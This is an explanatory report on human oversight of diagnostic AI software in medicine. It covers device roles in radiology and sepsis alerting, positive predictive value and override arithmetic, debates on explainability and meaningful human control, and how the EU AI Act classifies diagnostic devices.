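# Human Oversight of Diagnostic AI and the Limits of Explainability

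## Diagnostic AI software and the clinician who uses it

Diagnostic AI software takes patient data, such as a scan, a microscope slide, a heart tracing or a hospital record, and produces an output relevant to diagnosis, such as a marked region, a risk score or a list of possible diagnoses. Most of it is decision support, which gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Like any diagnostic test, it makes mistakes. Law and professional practice rely on the clinician to catch them through human oversight, in which a person monitors the system in use, judges its output, and can disregard the output, override it or stop the system. An override is any decision to depart from what the software recommends, whether right or wrong.

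Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 marketing authorisations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, including 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total. An authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the device. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in, whose users may hardly notice the AI.

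### Images, records and language models

In breast screening, a program such as Transpara gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a score of up to 10 for the risk of cancer and can mark suspicious regions. Its developers, like those of most image-reading software, trained it on images already labeled with the correct answers. However, Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that experienced specialists classify borderline bone marrow cells differently, so a program trained on their labels learns a professional convention along with the facts. A clinician's disagreement with the software therefore does not necessarily mean that the software has made an error.

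Risk-scoring software works from the patient's record. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, the organ failure that can follow a severe infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. The model computes a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 US hospitals were using the current version in August 2025.

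Large language models can propose diagnoses from a written case. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes one such tool, AI Consult, which runs inside the record system of a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya and suggests diagnoses and treatments during the visit. According to epocrates, it processes each note as the clinician types it and flags departures from national guidelines; the clinician chooses what to adopt, and the patient never sees the tool.

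Models of this kind can be very good on their own. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study of emergency patients in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model had only the electronic records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the model was working alone, so the comparison does not show how often a physician would have recognised the remaining third of its answers as wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites randomised studies in which a strong model did not necessarily improve the decisions of the physicians who used it.

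### Where the software sits in the work

The errors a clinician can catch depend on where the software is used in the workflow. Breast screening shows the options most clearly because two radiologists read every mammogram in many European programmes, so it is easy to see which reading the software replaces. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies of such arrangements, covering about a million screens.

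When software serves as the second reader in breast cancer screening, it replaces one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist and the software assess the same images separately, and if they agree on whether to recall the woman for further tests, that decision stands. If they disagree, another radiologist usually arbitrates, though a simpler version skips arbitration and recalls every woman flagged by either. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept both human readers and added the software after them. The radiologists could not see its results during the ordinary reading. Two or three senior readers looked at the images again, with the suspicious regions marked, only if the software had flagged a case that the first readers had decided not to recall.

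This role is attractive because someone commits to an answer before any machine output can sway them, and a disagreement automatically brings in another person. But the evidence for it is weaker than the numbers make it look, because several of the largest studies in the review simulated the arbitration from historical decisions. These simulations can estimate how many cancers the workflow would have found, but not how radiologists behave when they learn that a machine disagrees with them.

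Software can also mark up the images and show a score while the radiologist is reading. The radiologist alone makes the decision, but may see the marks and score before forming a view.

A triage tool determines which cases a human reads, in what order, or how many humans read them. The mildest form moves a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of the list, and the radiologist still reads everything. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial among the 13 studies, mammograms with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one, who saw the software's marks only at scores of 8 and 9. Women in the top 1% of risk were to return for tests unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive. This reverses the usual burden, because the clinician needs a reason to disagree with the software. In other triage schemes, the software reports the lowest-scoring examinations as normal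 and no human looks at them. This removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading in the studies that tried it. Some schemes also recall the highest-scoring women automatically.

When the software is the first reader, it produces the finding or the report, and the clinician confirms, edits or rejects it. First Read, an investigational product from Aidoc, drafts whole radiology reports from the images. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers a comparison on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases that Aidoc released at the end of November. The radiologist also has the images and can read them before the draft, but the role does not guarantee this, and a signature on the draft does not show whether it happened.

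An autonomous device acts on its own output. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes an EU certificate, announced by the Berlin company Vara in September 2026, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. DERM, a system for suspected skin cancer, works similarly in the British health service, which NICE advises on new treatments and technologies. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, a dermatologist reviews the lesions DERM classes as cancerous or pre-cancerous, and patients with benign lesions leave the urgent pathway, with or without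 a professional's review. Patients with black or brown skin get an extra human review for now, because the evidence for them is weaker.

In these uses, Vara's software and DERM can clear people without a clinician's review, but neither diagnoses cancer on its own. For mammograms that nobody reads, Vara checks the performance of the whole site instead. Monitoring software tracks cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns the site to full human reading if they drift outside set limits. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, 18 of them retrospective, advises against ruling out a significant finding based only on a negative AI result.

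### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Manufacturers usually quote these two, but both start from knowing who is ill, and a clinician looking at an alarm does not know that yet. The useful figure at that moment is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the disease. It depends on the test and also on prevalence, that is, how common the disease is among the people tested:

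$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have the disease, using software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The software flags 9 of the 10 people who have the disease and about 50 of the 990 who don't. Only 9 of the roughly 59 people flagged have the disease, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 15%. If 100 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same software would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 45, for a PPV of about 67%.

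Now consider the person who has to check those 59 alarms. Rejecting all of them unread would be correct 85% of the time and would lose every patient the software had found. Accepting them all would send 50 healthy people for further tests. The check is worth having only if the clinician can tell the 9 from the 50 by some means other than the alarm, and must keep trying to after a long run of false ones. The software's remaining error is somewhere else entirely, among some 941 people with a clean result. A clinician who looks only at alarms will never meet that patient. One who rereads everything will find the software right 940 times for each time it is wrong, which is a good way to learn to trust it. (Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output, covers both following a wrong alarm and missing what the software failed to flag.)

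Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The software in the example classifies 95% of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99%. Gitau makes the same criticism about bone marrow samples, where the cells that decide the diagnosis may be as few as 1% of the total.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays without showing clinicians its scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and PPV 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. Those figures count each stay once, but clinicians see alerts one at a time. When the researchers evaluated the predictions hour by hour, PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy,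 worsened performance in their simulation, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later, correct one. They used the model without local tuning. Wong and colleagues tested locally tuned versions in four health systems and still found a PPV between 13% and 26%, at thresholds set to catch 60% of cases.

In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down because someone has to check which detections are true.

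### Asking the software why

A clinician who receives an alarm that is probably false would like to know what caused it. Some models allow a direct answer. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which multiplied each item from the record by a fixed coefficient and added the results. Anyone with the coefficients could calculate how much a given laboratory value had contributed to a patient's score.

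A neural network, the type of model used in most recent image-reading software and all large language models, also multiplies and adds, but in many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and, in a common design, sets negative sums to zero before passing the results on. Training adjusts the weights, which are the network's parameters, in small steps until the outputs fit the examples, so nobody chooses their values. ResNet-18, a fairly small network that one of the breast triage studies used, has about 11 million parameters.

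Engineers can print out every weight in the network, but this does not help much in explaining a result. A weight in the first layer multiplies the brightness of a pixel, and the product is added to those from neighbouring pixels. The product affects the result only if that sum is above zero, and the same condition applies at each layer above. The same weight can therefore push the output towards cancer in one image and away from it in another, and no coefficient corresponds to a feature such as "mass with a spiky edge".

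Epic's second version is somewhere in between. It combines many decision trees that are easy to follow individually but not as an ensemble. It outperformed the first version at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, but Epic had also corrected other faults and added local tuning, so the gain cannot be attributed to the loss of readability.

Transparency, explanation and interpretability are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Transparency is the information a user gets about a system's purpose, performance, limits and working. For example, it is useful for ward staff to know that about one sepsis alert in seven is right, although this figure applies to the system overall and not to any individual patient. An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output. An opaque model can only have a post hoc explanation, which a second procedure produces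 after the output. In imaging this is often a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the output most. An inherently interpretable model, such as the logistic regression, is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation directly, provided the manufacturer discloses it.

Greengrass argues that reading an interpretable system can be part of verifying it, whereas a separately generated explanation is another output that somebody has to verify. Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not report what actually determined the model's output. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) can rarely be explained except by post hoc methods, and relays the argument that high-stakes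 decisions should use interpretable models by default. It treats the choice between an interpretable model and a more accurate opaque one as an ethical decision as well as a technical one.

Even a faithful explanation may leave out what the clinician most needs to know. Gitau describes a network that gives a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell, the type that counts towards a diagnosis of myeloma, and a 48% probability of being something else. The screen shows only "plasma cell". An overlay could show which part of the image led to that result, but the clinician would still not know that the two probabilities were nearly equal.

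One can easily argue that explanations should help, and about as easily that they will make wrong outputs seem more credible than they should. Evidence is needed to determine whether a clinician with the final say catches the software's errors, and whether an explanation makes that more likely.

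## Why a clinician's check is required, and when it can work

Doctors' organisations treat the clinician's final say as a matter of principle. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) accepts that software may perform some well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". The American Medical Association voted in June 2026 for policies that keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). There are several arguments for giving clinicians the final say, and they do not all support the same arrangement.

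### What the clinician is supposed to add

The most practical argument for a clinician's check is that the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give the example of a CT scan with what looks like an infectious mass, in a patient whose blood tests show no sign of infection. Software that reads only the scan cannot take the blood tests into account. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, add that the clinician can also consider the patient's values and circumstances. Following the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino, they separate three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They think no calculation can settle the third.

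Clinicians can check software by drawing on what they know about the patient that it doesn't have, but this works better for treatment than for diagnosis. A radiologist reading a batch of screening mammograms has usually never met the women and may have little beyond their age and earlier images. The clinician's advantage also shrinks as software uses more of the patient's record.

Another argument for a clinician's check is that people and machines make different mistakes. Image software can fail in ways that no specialist would. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. Anyone glancing at a husky in the snow would catch that error. But software trained on specialists' labels also picks up the specialists' habits, and a tumour hidden by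 dense tissue may be invisible to both. Even a careful clinician will not catch an error that they share with the software.

Another argument for a clinician's check is that someone must answer to the patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that software cannot do this, because it has no awareness of right and wrong and cannot take responsibility for anything. If they are right, a person must be responsible, but that person need not look at every case. A medical director could answer for a screening site where software clears the normal mammograms, and the WMA's wording allows this.

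Consent and trust raise a similar problem. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* asks how patients can meaningfully consent to an algorithm whose workings are unclear, or how clinicians can advise its use. A doctor who has looked at the case and can discuss it partly resolves this. But if the doctor only clicks through the results, the patient has consented to a review that isn't happening. Accountability and trust therefore both depend on whether the check does any good.

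### When a check raises accuracy

Suppose the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The clinician corrects a share $d$ of its errors but wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its correct outputs. Accuracy after the check is then

$$(1 - e) + e\,d - (1 - e)\,f$$

and the check helps only if

$$e\,d > (1 - e)\,f$$

Suppose software is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician corrects 60% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 50 errors and the clinician fixes 30. If the clinician also overturns 5% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 47.5 new errors, and accuracy still falls from 95% to 93.25%. If the clinician overturns only 1% of the correct outputs, that adds 9.5 new errors, and accuracy rises to 97.05%.

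For the check to work, the clinician has to be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the software and override it. They do not need to be more accurate than the software overall. The share of overrides that are right is the positive predictive value, with the clinician as the test and the software's errors as the disease.

That gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. The clinician has to be at least $(1-e)/e$ times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one:

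| Software's error rate | How many times likelier a wrong output must be to draw an override | Highest tolerable $f$ if $d$ is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

A clinician who corrects 60% of the software's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct diagnoses would raise accuracy from 95% to 97.05%. With software that is already 99% accurate, the same clinician would lower accuracy to 98.61%.

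Real clinicians probably do not hold $d$ and $f$ constant. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational to focus on other things when the system is nearly always right. A clinician who defers more will overturn fewer correct outputs but also correct fewer errors. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

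One option is to send the clinician only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with one answer is accepted as is, and a person chooses when there are several. In some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

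A worked example shows why this might work. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors fall among 100 cases that the software marks as uncertain, and the clinician checks only those. This clinician corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct outputs, which lowered accuracy when every case was checked. Now the clinician fixes 18 errors and adds 3.5, so accuracy rises to 96.45%. But the other 20 errors go unchecked, and the scheme depends on the software marking the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Gitau warns that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to wrong answers.

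Accuracy also weights all errors equally. In the earlier example of screening 1,000 people, a clinician who dismissed every alarm would correct about 50 errors and introduce 9. This passes the test above and raises accuracy from about 95% to 99%, but all 9 new errors are missed diagnoses. A fairer test would multiply the number of corrections by the harm each prevents, and the number of wrong overrides by the harm each causes. A check that lowers accuracy can then still be worth having if it catches missed cancers but causes some needless recalls. In the example where accuracy fell to 93.25%, each correction would have to prevent about 1.6 times as much harm as each wrong override causes.

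### What counts as control

The share of errors a clinician corrects depends on their situation as well as their skill. Philosophers have studied this using the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners wanted people to stay in charge of lethal force but had no detailed account of what being in charge involved.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control, since that person may do no more than push a button when a light goes on. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if the decision comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. If a machine is part of that process, the same conditions apply to the people and machine together.

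They derive the tracking condition from responsiveness. It requires the combined system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons bear on. Whether a system meets this condition depends partly on how it would respond if the circumstances were different. The wolf program fails because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Mammography software that had learned to recognise the scanner at a cancer clinic would also fail, however well it scored on images from that clinic.

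Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the tracing condition from ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be the operator. They discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If the system then locks the pilot out through no fault of the pilot's, responsibility may trace back to the engineers and inspectors. Designers also have a duty to make such checks feasible.

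On this account, diagnostic software that clears mammograms with no radiologist present could meet both conditions, provided it responds to the right features and someone who chose to install it understands its limits. A hospital where a radiologist signs every output could fail both. The account does not by itself justify a check on each case, and it does not settle whose reasons the system should track. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed how writers on health use the concept and found no robust version of it for the field.

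Sterz and colleagues are more useful on the individual overseer. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.
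- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. To be an effective overseer, they must also have fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, so the list is easier to apply than to enforce.

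### Sixty seconds per scan

A radiologist who has 60 seconds for each scan, with the software's marks already on the screen, would read 480 scans in an eight-hour day. If the software were wrong in 5% of them, the radiologist would see 24 wrong outputs, about one every 20 minutes, and none would be flagged as wrong.

A radiologist can always write a different report, so they seem to have causal power. But if disagreeing takes five minutes of typing and a phone call, each override uses up the time for five other scans. Sterz and colleagues would probably still call this a real option, since they distinguish unattractive options from fake ones, though a radiologist who is running late may not feel that difference.

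Time pressure reduces epistemic access most. A minute may be enough to look at the marked region and glance over the rest, but hardly enough to open the previous scans and the referral letter as well. The radiologist then lacks much of the knowledge of the patient that was supposed to justify the check. The marks also influence the check because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, people who see a system's output first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it.

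Self-control depends on whether anyone can give the 400th scan as much attention as the fourth. This radiologist's intentions may also be divided, because they must both finish the list and supervise the software, and the department will notice a late list much sooner than poor supervision. Even a rule meant to make overseers careful can backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report each override may let an output stand when they suspect it is wrong but cannot say why.

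Experienced radiologists recognise many abnormalities at a glance, and a minute may be plenty for a clearly normal image. Subtle cases are the problem, and the software is also more likely to be wrong about them. Sterz and colleagues suggest practising on known system errors, or withholding the output until the radiologist has formed a view, but this schedule leaves no time for either. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, responsibility for a missed cancer would seem to trace past the radiologist to whoever set the 60-second limit.

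### Cover for the system, blame for the operator

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better conditions would make human oversight work. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, but people often do so when they shouldn't. For instance, American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

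Green's more serious objection is that an ineffective check reassures people, which makes it easier to adopt a system they would otherwise reject. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, provided they used their discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If nobody would trust an algorithm without many overrides, the remedy is to improve it or stop using it.

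Similarly, a hospital could buy software that raises six false alerts for every true one, and answer any complaint by saying that a doctor reviews every alert.

One good reply is that much of Green's evidence comes from courts, the police and laboratory tasks, where overseers often have no quick way to find out who was right, whereas a radiologist can order a biopsy. Another is that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their algorithm's errors, as Green notes. Green also calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed.

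Green further argues that oversight requires people to control the quality of systems that predict better than they do. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't mean oversight must fail, because the overseer only has to be right in most of the cases they overturn. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, however, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct output, which makes Green's pessimism seem reasonable.

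Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after public review. In medicine, this kind of evidence is already required for drugs.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a person with limited control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at Three Mile Island, a group of Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The radiologist who signs a report after 60 seconds could easily be blamed in the same way.

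People in this position seem to sense how little control they have. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who did.

Philosophical accounts of responsibility offer clinicians a defence. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, someone who lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control was not morally responsible, so blaming them is a mistake. Tracing responsibility back leads to the people who designed the system or the schedule. These accounts help identify who deserves blame, but they don't stop a hospital from blaming the person who signed, and liability law determines who pays. Giving clinicians real control, or no longer claiming that they have it, would protect them more reliably.

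### Whether control needs an explanation

Omeljančiuk and colleagues include explainability among their requirements for meaningful control. This is plausible because someone who cannot see why the software reached its output seems badly placed to judge it.

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the general demand for explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. *"Just" accuracy?* disagrees with London about decisions that ration care, but it quotes the remark that opaque decisions "are commonplace in medicine". A plausible explanation can even cause harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent a cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Choosing a less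 accurate model because people can understand it also means missing more disease. London thinks hospitals should use software only for tasks on which it has been properly tested, preferably in prospective trials against current practice.

Both sides can cite a well-known pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved them. A doctor who sent an asthma patient home because of the low score could have killed them. The researchers who found the problem preferred a more transparent model, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it. London argues instead that the model accurately predicted deaths under existing practice, and that the mistake would be to use it for a question nobody had tested it on.

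In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) discusses the lithium example but still objects to opaque software, arguing that even reliable software erodes care if doctors cannot explain their decisions to patients. Chan would confine opaque software to patients in dire situations and to uses where the doctor can independently confirm the result, as with a spellchecker. Cinà and colleagues think diagnostic software is more like a radiography machine than a drug. Only specialists may operate those machines, because somebody has to understand how they fail. London also observes that a doctor's own judgement is opaque. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* agrees, but adds that one can at least question the doctor about the decision.

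The comparison with lithium seems to fail when clinicians have to check individual outputs. Trials show that lithium helps patients on average, and nobody expects the prescriber to spot the one tablet in 20 that is wrong. Human oversight requires clinicians to do something very similar with the software's outputs. London gives good reasons to use well-tested software that nobody can explain, but those reasons do not show that a clinician can check its individual outputs.

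A clinician needs grounds for doubt to contest a single output, and an explanation is only one source of them. Doctors can prescribe lithium without knowing its mechanism because they measure its level in the blood and monitor the patient. Similarly, a radiologist can dispute a nodule marked by the software by examining the image, comparing it with last year's scan or requesting a biopsy. A sepsis score calculated from dozens of entries in the patient's record is much harder to dispute because there is no single finding to examine. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque software that acts autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

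Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a separate objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to provide an explanation that helps with an individual patient, whether or not the clinician needs one. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the problem, users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible in the case before them, so they rely on unsupported intuition. For example, an overlay on a kidney does not show whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring whole systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

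Cinà and colleagues largely accept this for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, but they think medical records are different. If an explanation shows that the software treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the output for that patient. When many users report such doubts, the reports can also expose a fault in the system as a whole. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working understanding of an opaque system. These are reasonable claims about what explanations could do, but the laboratory example works only if the explanation is faithful.

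According to Greengrass, an unreliable output is manageable if a clinician can detect the error, can correct it without disproportionate effort, and has a workflow in which the error alone cannot stop other diagnoses from being considered or trigger a serious action. An explanation may help with detection, but it does not help a radiologist who sees the error and has no time to correct it.

An explanation can also raise overall accuracy while weakening the clinician's check. Suppose the clinician in the earlier example, who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct outputs, is given explanations that make every output more persuasive. The clinician now corrects 40% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs. Accuracy rises from 93.25% to 96.05%, because the software was usually right and the clinician interferes less. But the number of software errors that get past the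 clinician rises from 20 to 30 in every 1,000 cases.

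## What the EU AI Act requires of diagnostic devices

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a class that covers most diagnostic AI devices. The Act divides the work between a provider and a deployer, whose definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider, which for a medical device is the manufacturer, develops the system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, usually the hospital, uses the system under its own authority. The radiologist who does the checking appears in the Act only as a person to whom the hospital assigns oversight.

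The high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone who makes or uses a diagnostic device. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of the main oversight articles.

### How a device becomes high-risk

Article 6(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, sets two conditions for classifying an AI system as high-risk. First, the system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) in Section A. The Act's high-risk rules apply in full to products covered by Section A laws, but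 hardly at all to those covered by Section B laws.

For medical devices, the outside body is a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a device meets EU requirements. Whether a device needs one depends on its class under the MDR, which runs from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11 of the MDR's classification rules, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Very little diagnostic software can therefore be in class I. The IVDR covers software that works on samples such as blood or tissue, and has its own classes from A to D.

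The main guidance on how these laws fit together is a set of questions and answers from June 2025, whose official page is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). Two groups of member state representatives endorsed it, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board. In this guidance, MDCG (2025) sorts devices as follows:

| Device | Needs a notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
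|---|---|---|
| Most MDR class I devices | No | No |
| MDR class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices a hospital makes for its own use | No | No |

The exemption for in-house devices leaves a gap in the AI Act's oversight rules. The MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device under certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital could therefore use a sepsis model it trained itself without the oversight rules applying, although its doctors would need to check the scores just as carefully. A general-purpose chatbot also falls outside the rules if its provider does not intend it for a medical purpose, even if a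 doctor types a case into it.

AI inside a larger device, such as software that sets the radiation dose on a CT scanner, can become high-risk as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this term in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written for the earlier definition, treat false negatives and false positives as possible failures. The change probably makes little difference to diagnostic software, which is usually a device in its own right and so can be high-risk without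 being a safety component.

### One chest X-ray program

A program that marks suspected nodules and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and scores each mark is a medical device, because its manufacturer sells it to help radiologists make diagnoses. Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa, and probably in a higher class because a patient with an overlooked collapsed lung can deteriorate badly. In any of these classes, a notified body must assess the device. The program therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk.

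Having a radiologist make the final decision does not change this classification. Article 6(3) exempts only systems in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Some of those systems are exempt because they only improve on a task a person has already finished. A program that checks an X-ray after the radiologist has reported on it may fit that description, but it is not covered by the exemption. Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports the Commission's view that human involvement has no effect on classification. Human oversight is instead one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

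The AI Act does not raise the program's class under the MDR. The MDR assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer does not need a second approval procedure and keeps a single technical file. However, notified bodies review the technical files of only a sample of devices in classes IIa and IIb, so it is possible that nobody outside the company examines how this particular program supports oversight. They must review at least one representative device in each generic group for class IIb, and at least one in each broader category for class IIa. MDCG confirms that the same sampling applies to high-risk AI.

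### What the manufacturer must build

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of 27 July 2026). Paragraph 1 requires the manufacturer to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The requirement therefore applies to the layout of a radiologist's screen. The Act does not define "effectively", which causes most of the difficulty in applying Article 14.

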